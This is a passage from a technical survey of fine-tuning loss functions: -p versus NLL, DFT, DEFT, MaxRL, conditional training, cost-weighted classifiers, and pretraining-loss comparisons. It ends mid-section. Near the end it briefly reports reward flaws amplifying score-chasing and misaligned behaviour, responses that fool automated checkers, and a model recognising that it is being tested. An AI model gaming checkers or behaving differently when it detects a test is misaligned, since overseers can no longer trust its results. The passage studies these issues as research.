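Most of the remedies so far change the examples, the prompt or the way training presents the answer. A simpler remedy keeps the demonstrations unchanged and adjusts how strongly the model reacts to each token in them. NLL gives the most weight to unlikely tokens, so a developer who suspects that many of these are noise can replace the logarithm with another function, often by editing a single line of code.

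### How hard each loss pulls

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated token, and let the loss on that token be $f(p)$, where $f$ is any differentiable function that falls as $p$ rises. NLL is the case $f(p) = -\log p$. If $z$ is the token's logit, the softmax gives $p = e^z/(e^z + C)$, where $C$ collects the other tokens' terms, so $dp/dz = p(1-p)$. By the chain rule, a step downhill raises the correct logit in proportion to

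$$-\frac{df}{dz} = -f'(p)\,p\,(1-p)$$

The pull of a loss on a token's logit is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the token's probability $p$, multiplied by $p(1-p)$. For $-\log p$ the derivative is $-1/p$, so the pull is $1-p$. For $-p$ the derivative is $-1$, so the pull is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.01$ the pull is 0.99 under $-\log p$ and 0.0099 under $-p$, a hundredfold difference. At $p = 0.6$ it is 0.4 and 0.24. So $-\log p$ pulls hardest on surprising tokens, while $-p$ barely pulls on them and pulls hardest on tokens to which the model already gives a probability near 0.5.

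Both losses belong to a family with one adjustable number, $\alpha$:

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{pull} = p^\alpha(1-p)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0 this becomes NLL, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is $-p$ plus a constant. The pull peaks at $p = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so with $\alpha = 10$ it is strongest on tokens the model already gives a probability of about 0.91. Li and colleagues call losses like $-p$ prior-leaning, because they rely on the model's predictions from before fine-tuning, and call losses like NLL prior-averse.

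Changing $\alpha$ also changes the optimal prediction. In the earlier example, "yes" follows the context 70% of the time and "no" 30%. NLL is lowest when the model predicts 0.7 and 0.3, while the expected value of $-p$ is lowest when the model always predicts "yes". Between these two losses, at $\alpha = 0.5$, the best prediction for "yes" is about 0.84. For any $\alpha$ below 1, the optimum is proportional to $\mu^{1/(1-\alpha)}$, where $\mu$ is the data distribution, so a larger $\alpha$ gives a sharper distribution. This matters little for a maths problem with one right answer, but it is a drawback if the developer wants varied stories or calibrated probabilities.

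### Strong, intermediate and weak starting points

Li and colleagues compared these losses across 8 base models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains. Their main experiments used maths problems, medical questions and puzzles in which the model reads a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. They ranked the tasks by the average probability a model gives to the demonstrated tokens before fine-tuning. The results below are typical. The maths and medical scores are averages over several benchmarks, and the puzzle score is the percentage of exact answers.

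| Task | Model | Average $p$ before training | Untrained | $-\log p$ | $-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

In maths, $-p$ beat NLL for all four models. A cruder fix, which kept NLL but skipped every token with a probability below 0.2, did about as well, bringing the model in the table to 38.16. In a test on a smaller maths model, most of the damage from NLL came from the least likely 10% of tokens. In medicine, neither loss had a consistent advantage.

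The puzzle result is less solid than it looks, because the other three models got fewer than 1.5% of answers exactly right with either loss. Better evidence for NLL on unfamiliar tasks comes from tests in seven languages with little training text, including Swahili and Yoruba. NLL scored higher in every language for both models tested. On Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 16.2%, compared with 13.3% for the other loss.

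The preference for $-p$ also seems to grow with model size. On general instruction-following, models trained with $-p$ won 41.0% of comparisons against NLL-trained ones at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. Size may not be the whole explanation, though. Li and colleagues present this as a test in which only model size varies, but they used different batch sizes and a learning rate fifty times higher for the smallest model than for the largest.

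Their theory measures a model by the chance that a token it samples matches the true next token, and compares how fast each loss raises that chance at the very start of training. They assume that a weak model gives every token the same probability, and that in at least 70% of cases a strong model's probabilities for the true token and the demonstrated token add up to at least 0.55. With some further simplifications, the strong model improves faster with $-p$ and the weak one with NLL.

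The theory allows the demonstrated token to differ from the true one. When the two are the same, the NLL gradient is the $-p$ gradient multiplied by $1/p$, so NLL raises the model's accuracy faster in any single context. The advantage of $-p$ therefore seems to come from demonstrated tokens that are wrong.

One of Li and colleagues' experiments supports this reading. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on a set of science questions it could already answer 82% of the time. With clean labels, NLL reached 95.0% and $-p$ reached 93.4%. After they corrupted a small share of the labels, NLL fell to 27.0% while $-p$ still reached 91.6%. They classify the clean version as "model weak" and the noisy version as "model strong", although both use the same model and task. Treating the strength of the model and the noise in the data as separate variables would be clearer. A strong model helps $-p$ because its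 low probabilities are a fairly good sign that something is wrong with the demonstration.

### Fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with a badly scaled reward

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrived at the same update from the equivalence described earlier, between the NLL gradient and a policy gradient with a reward of $1/p$ for the demonstrated text. They write it for a whole response $y^\star$:

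$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^\star]}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y = y^\star]$ is 1 for the demonstrated response and 0 for every other. The probability of sampling that response cancels the factor $1/p_\theta$, which leaves the ordinary gradient. A response with very low probability under the model gets a very large weight, which the paper blames for unstable training and poor generalisation.

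Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) cancels the $1/p$ weight in the gradient by multiplying the loss on each token by the token's probability $p$. The loss becomes $-\mathrm{sg}(p)\log p$, where $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) means that factor is treated as a constant during differentiation. The gradient is then $-p \cdot \nabla p / p = -\nabla p$, which is the gradient of $-p$.

They trained five models on 100,000 worked maths solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.92 on five benchmarks before this training, 18.01 after training with NLL and 31.58 after training with DFT. On AIME 2024, a hard maths competition, the 7-billion-parameter version started at 6.68 and scored 2.48 after NLL and 8.56 after DFT. On a standard coding test, DFT raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 62.2 to 67.7, while NLL lowered it to 54.9.

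The reinforcement learning argument only partly explains these gains. It concerns the probability of a whole response, but the method that works applies the correction token by token. When Wu and colleagues weighted each response by its full probability, the average was 15.75, slightly below the untrained model. The weights were too small for the model to learn anything. For example, a 100-token response with a probability of 0.9 at every token has a total probability of about 0.00003. Wu and colleagues also call the factor $1/p$ a distortion, but it makes the data distribution the optimum of NLL and lets a model learn things to which it currently assigns low probability.

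Wu and colleagues found that this matters for factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, NLL raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. They conclude that DFT tends to reinforce a model's existing predictions, so NLL is the safer choice for teaching facts.

### Letting the model's uncertainty set the exponent

If a large $\alpha$ suits familiar material and a small one suits unfamiliar material, the loss could use a different $\alpha$ for each token. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* with Dynamic Entropy Fine-Tuning (DEFT). They split the pull $p^\alpha(1-p)$ into the error, $1-p$, and a gate, $p^\alpha$, which scales the error. They set $\alpha$ to the sum of the squared probabilities over the vocabulary, $\sum_v p_v^2$, which is close to 1 when the model puts nearly all its probability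 on one token and close to 0 when it spreads the probability over many.

Suppose the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.01 in two different contexts. In the first, the model spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, so $\alpha = 0.01$ and the pull is about 0.95, nearly the same as under NLL. In the second, the model puts 0.98 on another token, so $\alpha$ is about 0.96 and the pull is about 0.012, nearly the same as under $-p$. DEFT therefore pulls strongly towards the demonstrated token when the model's probability is spread out, and only weakly when it is concentrated on another token. A loss that depends only on the demonstrated token's probability must give the same pull in both contexts.

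DEFT worked reasonably well. On maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.55 with DEFT, 35.84 with $-p$ and 23.46 with NLL, though the 1.5-billion-parameter version did better with $-p$ (32.14) than with DEFT (30.35). Results in medicine were close. On a mixture of general and mathematical data, where no single $\alpha$ should suit everything, a small Qwen model averaged 24.04 with DEFT, 23.23 with $-p$ and 22.26 with NLL.

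The puzzle scores are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B solved 42.97% of the puzzles after training with DEFT and only 0.78% with NLL. But Li and colleagues got 35.20% from NLL with the same model and kind of puzzle, so a poor baseline may account for most of the gap. Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning, an earlier method that also uses the model's uncertainty, scored 47.66%, slightly better than DEFT.

The theory also contains a mistake. Wang and colleagues call the objectives entropic because they link each value of $\alpha$ to a generalised measure of entropy, through a theorem in which the data distribution is the optimum for every $\alpha$. The "yes" and "no" example is a counterexample. At $\alpha = 1$, predicting 0.7 and 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.42, while always predicting "yes" has an expected loss of 0.30. The experiments don't depend on the theorem, but a developer should expect DEFT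 to sharpen the data distribution, at least where the model is confident.

Wang and colleagues also tracked $\alpha$ while they trained a Llama model. On maths it rose from 0.65 and settled near 0.95, and on the puzzles it rose from about 0.05 to 0.45. By this measure, the loss that suits a model changes over a training run.

### Long reasoning

The maths results for $-p$ come mostly from short, tidy solutions. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also tests longer ones. It studies distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's output, and compares $-\log p$ with $-p$ on three sets of maths solutions. The simple set came from NuminaMath, the collection that the three groups above used for maths. A Qwen3 model wrote the medium set in its ordinary mode and the complex set in its "thinking" mode, where the output includes tentative ideas,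 doubts and backtracking. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks.

| Solutions | Average tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, $-\log p$ | Qwen2.5-7B, $-p$ | Qwen3-14B, $-\log p$ | Qwen3-14B, $-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 426 | 19.9 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 43.0 |
| Medium | 1,337 | 39.2 | 39.6 | 47.5 | 48.4 |
| Complex | 9,062 | 46.4 | 17.0 | 56.1 | 48.0 |

The other two students followed the same pattern, with $-p$ ahead on simple solutions and behind on complex ones. Training Qwen2.5-7B on complex solutions with $-p$ left it below the untrained model's score of 20.1. Each student in the table scored highest when trained with NLL on the complex solutions.

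Yu and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that unlikely tokens are mostly noise in short solutions, whereas in long ones many are words like "wait" and "alternatively", at which the reasoning changes direction. A loss that gives these words little weight would then fail to teach the student when to change direction. The lengths of the students' answers fit this account in some cases. After training on complex solutions with $-p$, Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 29,000 tokens per answer, against 14,000 with NLL, as if it had not learned to stop. A smaller Qwen3 student had the opposite problem and wrote about half as much with $-p$ as with NLL. Yu and colleagues did not tune the training settings separately for each loss, so the size of the gaps is uncertain, but the lack of tuning probably doesn't explain all of a drop from 46.4 to 17.0.

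These results complicate the idea that $-p$ is the right loss for a strong model. Maths is the standard example of a domain where base models are strong, yet NLL works better there once the demonstrations contain a way of working that the student lacks, so familiarity with the subject isn't enough to make $-p$ the better choice.

There is also some sign of the sharper optimum. On the medium set, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student did slightly better per attempt with $-p$ (44.1%) than with NLL (42.8%). But when given 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 62.5% of the problems at least once with $-p$, compared with 69.6% with NLL. The gap was similar for Qwen2.5-7B and small for the other two models. A model that keeps giving the same answer gains less from repeated attempts, which matters if the developer plans to sample many answers or to follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

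### The objection that surprising tokens carry what is new

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, object to down-weighting surprising tokens at all, because someone who fine-tunes a model on new names, new facts or a new language wants it to learn exactly those tokens. They accept that training on these tokens also does the most damage to the model's existing abilities, but they would control the damage through the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, without changing NLL.

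Their argument starts from a bound on forgetting, which they measure as the rise in the model's loss on old tasks. For a step with learning rate $\eta$ on a batch of examples whose average loss is $L$, they prove that

$$\text{forgetting} \;\le\; C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} \;+\; C_2\,\eta^2 L$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The square root appears because the size of the gradient is at most proportional to the square root of the loss. To keep the main term constant, they set $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{L}$. When the average loss falls from 4 to 1, for example, the learning rate doubles. In practice they use a running average of the loss and cap the learning rate. Within each batch, every token keeps the relative weight that NLL gives it. They call the method FINCH.

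They tested it by teaching models facts about 200 invented authors, who could not have appeared in the pretraining data. Qwen3-4B scored 53.5% on multiple-choice questions about the authors before training, 83.5% after standard SFT, 55.8% after DFT and 83.3% after FINCH. Standard SFT lowered the model's average score on four general benchmarks by 9.6 points and DFT lowered it by 1.1, while FINCH raised it by 0.1. DFT therefore avoided forgetting largely because it taught the model little about the authors. A low fixed learning rate was a poor substitute for FINCH, as the model scored 65.8% on the author questions and lost 1.5 points on the general benchmarks.

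This is good evidence against $-p$ for teaching facts, and it agrees with Wu and colleagues' results on Natural Questions. It is weaker evidence for keeping NLL in general. Prashant and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where the hard tokens contain what the model needs to learn, and they tested models only up to 8 billion parameters. They prove their upper bound for a simpler optimiser than the one they used, and they don't claim the bound is tight. FINCH also can't distinguish a wrong label from a new fact in the same batch, so it would probably not fix NLL's poor results on the corrupted science questions. *InfoSFT* (2026) proposes a compromise in the loss itself, giving the most weight to tokens of middling probability. Its rationale is that uniform weighting and weighting by $p$ both handle the trade-off between learning and forgetting badly.

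These experiments give no reason to expect one fixed loss to be best. How strongly training should raise the probability of a surprising token depends on what the model already knows, which changes as it trains, and on whether the token is worth learning. Li and colleagues suggest objectives that adapt during training, and DEFT is an attempt at one, but its rule for setting $\alpha$ is still a guess people made in advance. The rule also uses only the model's own probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.01 could be a typo, a synonym, the name of an invented author or the "wait" that starts a useful correction, and those probabilities can't reliably distinguish them. A better test is whether training on the token improves something the developer can measure, such as accuracy on held-out problems or people's preferences between responses. This is the main reason for fitting the loss, or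 a weight for each token, to such a measure instead of choosing it by hand.

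## The case that the data, not the loss, is the limit

A developer who can measure whether a response is good can keep NLL and use the measure to choose the training text, instead of building it into the loss. Defenders of likelihood training can therefore accept every failure described so far and still argue that the remedy is better examples. When answers are simply right or wrong, reinforcement learning is itself close to likelihood training on a particular dataset. This weakens the objection that reinforcement learning teaches models things that demonstrations don't.

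### Training on the model's own successes

Let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ is correct and 0 if it is not. The model's success rate on the prompt is

$$P(x) = \sum_y r(x,y)\, p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

To differentiate its logarithm, divide the gradient of $P$ by $P$ and use the fact that $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$:

$$\nabla_\theta \log P(x) = \sum_y \frac{r(x,y)\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{P(x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

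The fraction is zero for wrong answers. For a correct answer, it is the probability that the model gives that answer, given that it answers correctly. The sum is therefore an average over the model's own successes:

$$\nabla_\theta \log P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, r=1)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the NLL gradient, with the sign flipped, on demonstrations that the model wrote itself. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves the identity and uses it to build a method called MaxRL. The model writes $N$ answers to each prompt, a checker marks them, and the update averages $\nabla \log p$ over the $K$ correct ones. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, uses the same samples but divides the sum by $N$ instead of $K$.

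Suppose a model solves a hard prompt 10% of the time and an easy one 90% of the time, and that in ten attempts at each it gets one correct answer on the hard prompt and nine on the easy one. REINFORCE gives every correct answer a weight of 1/10, so the hard prompt has a total weight of 0.1 and the easy prompt 0.9. MaxRL gives the one correct answer to the hard prompt a weight of 1 and each correct answer to the easy prompt a weight of 1/9, so the two prompts count equally. REINFORCE follows the gradient of the success rate unchanged. MaxRL multiplies that gradient by 10 for the hard prompt and by 1.1 for the easy one, while GRPO, a popular method that divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, multiplies it by 3.3 for both.

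Ten attempts at the hard prompt contain no correct answer 35% of the time, and the update is then zero. On average, the hard prompt therefore gets about 65% of the easy prompt's weight. Both *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* and *RL2ML* (2026) describe what happens with a limited number of samples through the series

$$\log P = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-P)^k}{k}$$

where $(1-P)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail. MaxRL with $N$ samples optimises the first $N$ terms, and REINFORCE optimises only the first. For the easy prompt, the first term is −0.1, close to the full value of −0.105. For the hard prompt it is −0.9, while the full value is −2.303. Standard reinforcement learning thus approximates likelihood training well on prompts the model usually solves and badly on prompts it rarely solves.

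In image classification experiments, where exact likelihood training is possible, REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from a low starting accuracy, while MaxRL with enough samples closely followed ordinary cross-entropy training. On a million mazes, a small transformer trained using MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat one trained using RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE, with 128 attempts. When Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on about 50,000 maths problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four test sets. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO for the same result.

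MaxRL as published is not quite pure likelihood training. To reduce noise, it subtracts the average reward, so if one attempt in ten succeeds, the success gets a weight of 0.9 and each failure gets −0.1. This changes the average update very little, but it does explicitly push down the probability of wrong answers. MaxRL also requires rewards of 0 or 1. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to scores anywhere in between. Song and colleagues describe the extension's target as an average, over every possible pass mark between 0 and 1, of the model's distribution over the answers that score above that mark.

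### One likelihood loss from start to finish

If reinforcement learning is likelihood training on one more source of text, a developer can mix its samples with web pages and demonstrations in the same batch. Song and colleagues do this in a system they call unified training. Every token has a weight in the loss: 1 for ordinary text and demonstrated responses, 0 for prompts and wrong answers, and $1/\hat{P}$ for the model's own correct answers, where $\hat{P}$ is the fraction of its attempts at that prompt that succeeded. The usual sequence of pretraining, midtraining and reinforcement learning is the special case in which the developer uses one source at a time.

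In a controlled study, researchers pretrained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens of general text. The midtraining corpus had 510 million tokens of worked solutions to logic puzzles, and the reinforcement learning tasks required new combinations of the same reasoning steps. Staged runs went through these stages in order. Unified runs mixed puzzle solutions into the last part of pretraining and kept some of them during reinforcement learning. Some tests used puzzles of the sizes seen in midtraining, others used the larger sizes seen in reinforcement learning, and the hardest used puzzles larger than any in training.

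Averaged over two random seeds, the best unified runs were more accurate than the best staged run in all three tests. The best unified runs trained on the solutions two to four times during pretraining, whereas extra midtraining eventually hurt the staged models. The advantage depended on the computing budget. On the two easier tests, staged training was more accurate at intermediate budgets, and unified training was more accurate at the smallest and the larger ones. On the hardest test, unified training did best at almost every budget.

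Before reinforcement learning, the staged model was also more accurate on puzzles of familiar size than any of the unified models that later overtook it. A developer who chose data by its immediate effect on puzzle accuracy would therefore have picked the wrong mixture.

In larger runs, Song and colleagues trained a 760-million-parameter model on 12,000 maths problems for 12,000 updates, with between 0 and 5% of the tokens coming from a general midtraining corpus of 240 million tokens. Maths accuracy stayed about level, falling slightly at higher proportions, while the model solved more problems at least once in repeated attempts. Its loss on held-out midtraining text fell below its starting value with every nonzero proportion, whereas staged training raised it. Coding accuracy fell with the added text, but stopping the mixing halfway through restored some of it. After all the models went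 through the same reinforcement learning on coding problems, the unified ones were more accurate than the staged one on both coding tests, and the model with 5% mixing did best.

These results support the view that data and timing matter, but they do not compare likelihood with a rival loss, since the staged models also used MaxRL. When Song and colleagues varied the objective and kept the mixture at 2%, REINFORCE gave higher maths accuracy and preserved general knowledge better, while MaxRL solved more problems in repeated attempts. They also tried separate losses for the midtraining text and the model's own answers, combined with a fixed coefficient. That did worse on two of the puzzle tests and often better on the third.

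The experiments are small, and most runs involved reinforcement learning on one kind of task. Song and colleagues have no general rule for choosing the mixture, so a developer has to find a good one by trial and error. The standard the developer uses to compare mixtures is an outer objective, even if it is unwritten.

### Text the model might have written anyway

Another argument for the data side comes from forgetting. Fine-tuning on demonstrations tends to damage a model's other abilities more than reinforcement learning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared models with similar performance on a new task and found that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned model, measured on that task, predicted how much the model forgot. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting because it tended to find solutions close to the original model.

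The MaxRL identity gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly in a short style 9% of the time and in a long style 1% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. Its correct answers are then 90% short and 10% long. Of all distributions with no wrong answers, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model, $\ln 10 = 2.303$ nats. If someone else's demonstrations are all in the long style, a model that fits them perfectly is just as accurate, but its divergence from the original is $\ln 100 = 4.605$ nats.

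Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because of the source of its training data or because of its algorithm. In a toy task, a network had to indicate whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind, so many answers were equally correct. Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the labels were always correct and as close as possible to the network's original predictions. In their language model experiments, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like standard reinforcement learning, while one that also learned from bad examples, but used a fixed dataset, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence that on-policy data accounts for much of reinforcement learning's advantage, at least in reducing forgetting.

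On-policy training doesn't require a reward. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) puts a demonstration in the model's prompt and uses the resulting predictions to teach the same model without the demonstration. The student trains on text it has written itself, which also reduces the mismatch between training and generation that makes errors compound. The student learned new tasks better than a model trained with SFT, and forgot less. But the method also changes the loss, to the reverse KL, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the data and how much from the loss.

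Staying close to the original model does not always help. A model whose training data never mentioned an invented author will almost never name that author's books correctly, however many answers it samples, so someone has to supply the titles. The same applies to any skill with a success rate near zero. MaxRL gives rare successes a large weight, but only after the model has sampled one.

### Labelling bad text instead of removing it

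Keeping only the successes discards whatever a model could learn from the failures. Plain NLL can use the failures too, if a label marks them as bad. Korbak and colleagues (2023) tested this idea, called conditional training, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They automatically scored passages of the training corpus and put one marker before those that scored well and another before those that scored badly. The model learned both kinds of text with the ordinary loss, and at test time they began each prompt with the marker for good text.

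The researchers tested conditional training on three problems: toxic language, leaked personal information and badly formatted Python code. They compared it with deleting the bad text, with an unlikelihood penalty and with losses that weight text by its score. Conditional training generally offered the best trade-off, cutting the rate of unwanted content by up to a factor of ten while largely preserving general ability. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same feedback. The models were about the size of GPT-2 small, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the method would work in a modern model.

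Later methods use labels in similar ways. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025) flags harmful passages with a special marker during pretraining and steers the model away from that marker during generation. Tan and colleagues' inoculation prompting does something similar during fine-tuning.

Conditional training and MaxRL aim to learn much the same distribution, that of responses given that they are good. MaxRL makes this distribution the model's default, whereas a conditionally trained model can still write bad text and produces less of it when the prompt contains the right marker. Keeping that ability can be useful, because the model may also be able to recognise bad text. But some other prompt might bring the bad behaviour back, as happened with inoculation prompting.

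### Adding the costs of errors after training

A developer may also want the loss to reflect human priorities about which errors matter most. Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than raising a false alarm, so a common practice is to multiply the loss on pneumonia cases by a large number. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), tested this practice against the simpler one of training a classifier with ordinary cross-entropy and then adjusting its predictions to reflect those priorities.

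If $q_y$ is the predicted probability of class $y$ and $w_y$ is the weight on that class, the adjusted prediction is

$$p_y = \frac{w_y\, q_y}{\sum_{u} w_u\, q_u}$$

With two classes and a weight of 99 to 1 on pneumonia, a 5% probability of pneumonia becomes 84%, a 50% probability becomes 99%, and a 90% probability becomes 99.9%. In theory, a model trained directly on the weighted loss should make the same predictions.

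In practice, Autor and colleagues found that ordinary training with a later adjustment gave a lower average weighted loss than weighted training in all seven comparisons, even though only weighted training had minimised that loss directly. On chest X-rays with the 99-to-1 weight on pneumonia, weighted training reached an average loss of 0.805 over five runs, and ordinary training with the adjustment reached 0.749. For cats in a standard set of small photographs, the losses were 0.033 and 0.024. For one lung condition, the gap was only 0.214 to 0.211. The final classifications improved less than the losses did, and in two of the comparisons they did not improve at all.

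Their explanation is that a classifier has to learn what distinguishes the images as well as decide what to predict, and that the weighted loss encourages the right decision but weakens the training signal for learning. Under that loss, the best prediction for an image with a 50% chance of pneumonia is already 99%, so finding a feature that raises the chance to 90% barely changes the loss. This explanation may be incomplete, because heavy weights also let a small share of the images dominate the updates, which makes training noisier. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that the best training loss is the one that matches what people want.

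Weighted training still beat ordinary predictions that nobody had adjusted, so the human priorities were needed. In these tasks, it was better to add them after learning than during it. Adding them afterwards is harder with language models. A classifier has only a few outputs to adjust, but a chatbot has too many possible responses for anyone to multiply each one by its value and renormalise. The practical substitutes are to sample several responses and choose one, or to train the model further.

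### Similar pretraining loss, different abilities

Recent figures from Anthropic and OpenAI show how much that further training can matter. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models and proposed that developers use pretraining loss to set shared limits on progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most other techniques harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

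The table shows some numbers from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
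|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models gained 10.5 points with no visible change in loss, and OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum.

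Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a broader estimate from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. The 95% confidence interval for that share is 35% to 75%. Ivanov also points out that a high loss does not prove that a model is weak, since a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable.

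So a low pretraining loss does not by itself determine what a model can do after the rest of its training, but it is still informative. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, and Ivanov's two variables together account for 90% of the variation in scores among his models.

The figures are weaker evidence on whether NLL is the bottleneck, because they measure how well a model fits one body of text, while the later training used other text and other feedback. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can be a form of likelihood training, as MaxRL is, so either better data or a better objective could explain the gains. Equal losses also don't prove that two models share a base, and o1 and o3, unlike GPT-4o, reason at length before they answer. The index measures capability, and a model can become more capable without becoming more honest or better at following instructions.

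According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that developers could respond to a cap on pretraining loss by moving ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. His concern shows how blurred the boundary between pretraining and reinforcement learning is. Unified training already mixes the two, for reasons unrelated to a cap.

### Choosing what counts as a success

MaxRL and conditional training both need someone to decide which text is good. That decision does the work of an objective, even though it enters through the data. For whole responses, the equivalence is exact. If $\mu$ is the distribution of responses in a dataset and $w(y)$ is any weight that is never negative, then

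$$-\sum_y \mu(y)\, w(y) \log p(y) = -Z \sum_y \mu_w(y) \log p(y), \qquad \mu_w(y) = \frac{\mu(y)\, w(y)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average weight. Giving a demonstration a weight of 3 has the same effect as putting three copies of it in the file. An algorithm that learns such weights has learned a loss and a dataset at once, and no experiment could tell which of them was responsible for the result.

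Admitting ignorance was the best candidate for a behaviour that likelihood can't teach, and it shows both how much the data argument explains and what it leaves open. If only correct answers count as successes, "I don't know" never succeeds, so a model does best by always guessing. If "I don't know" also counts as a success, the model does best by always saying it.

Suppose a correct answer gets a weight of 1, "I don't know" gets 0.75 and a wrong answer gets 0. These are the earlier scores of 1, 0 and −3, shifted and rescaled so that no weight is negative. REINFORCE with these rewards is weighted likelihood training on the model's own responses, and its optimum has the same 75% threshold for answering. This seriously weakens the wrong-optimum claim, because the loss keeps its logarithm and the behaviour is right for whatever facts the model has learned. But no collection of facts could have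 supplied the number 0.75, because it depends on somebody's decision about how bad a wrong answer is.

A definition of success also leaves much unspecified. When every response a model gives to a prompt succeeds, the MaxRL gradient is zero. If half of those responses rest on sound reasoning and half on a trick that fools the checker, the objective doesn't favour the sound ones. Using more computation to draw more samples doesn't help, because it only makes MaxRL follow the same definition of success more closely.

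Flawed definitions are a practical problem at large developers. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments (tasks with automatic scoring), and Kaplan thinks a flaw in even one reward can amplify misaligned behaviour and a tendency to chase scores, according to 机器之心. Kaplan also compared four models post-trained in the same period. In Anthropic's automated audit, the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misalignment and the most capable, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67 (lower is better). He takes this as early evidence that a stronger pretrained model generalises better from alignment training, though Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

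Choosing or repeating examples can't easily reproduce every change to the loss. A penalty on bad text has a negative weight, and adding copies of a text can't make the model less likely to write it. Selecting whole responses also can't reproduce weights that differ from token to token, because removing one bad word from a demonstration changes the meaning of the words after it. For other objectives, the data argument is persuasive about the logarithm, which seems able to teach a wide range of behaviours given the right text and weights. It gives much less guidance on where those weights should come from. A developer can set them by hand, get them from a checker or fit them to measured results. If the developer fits them, the defence of likelihood becomes a case for learning part of the objective.

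## How a loss function can be learned

Fitting a loss to measured results is a bilevel problem, with one training run inside another. Researchers developed most of the methods for solving it before large language models existed, using image classifiers, small translation models and robots.

### The bilevel problem

Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $\phi$ the parameters of the loss, which could be one weight or a whole neural network. The bilevel problem is

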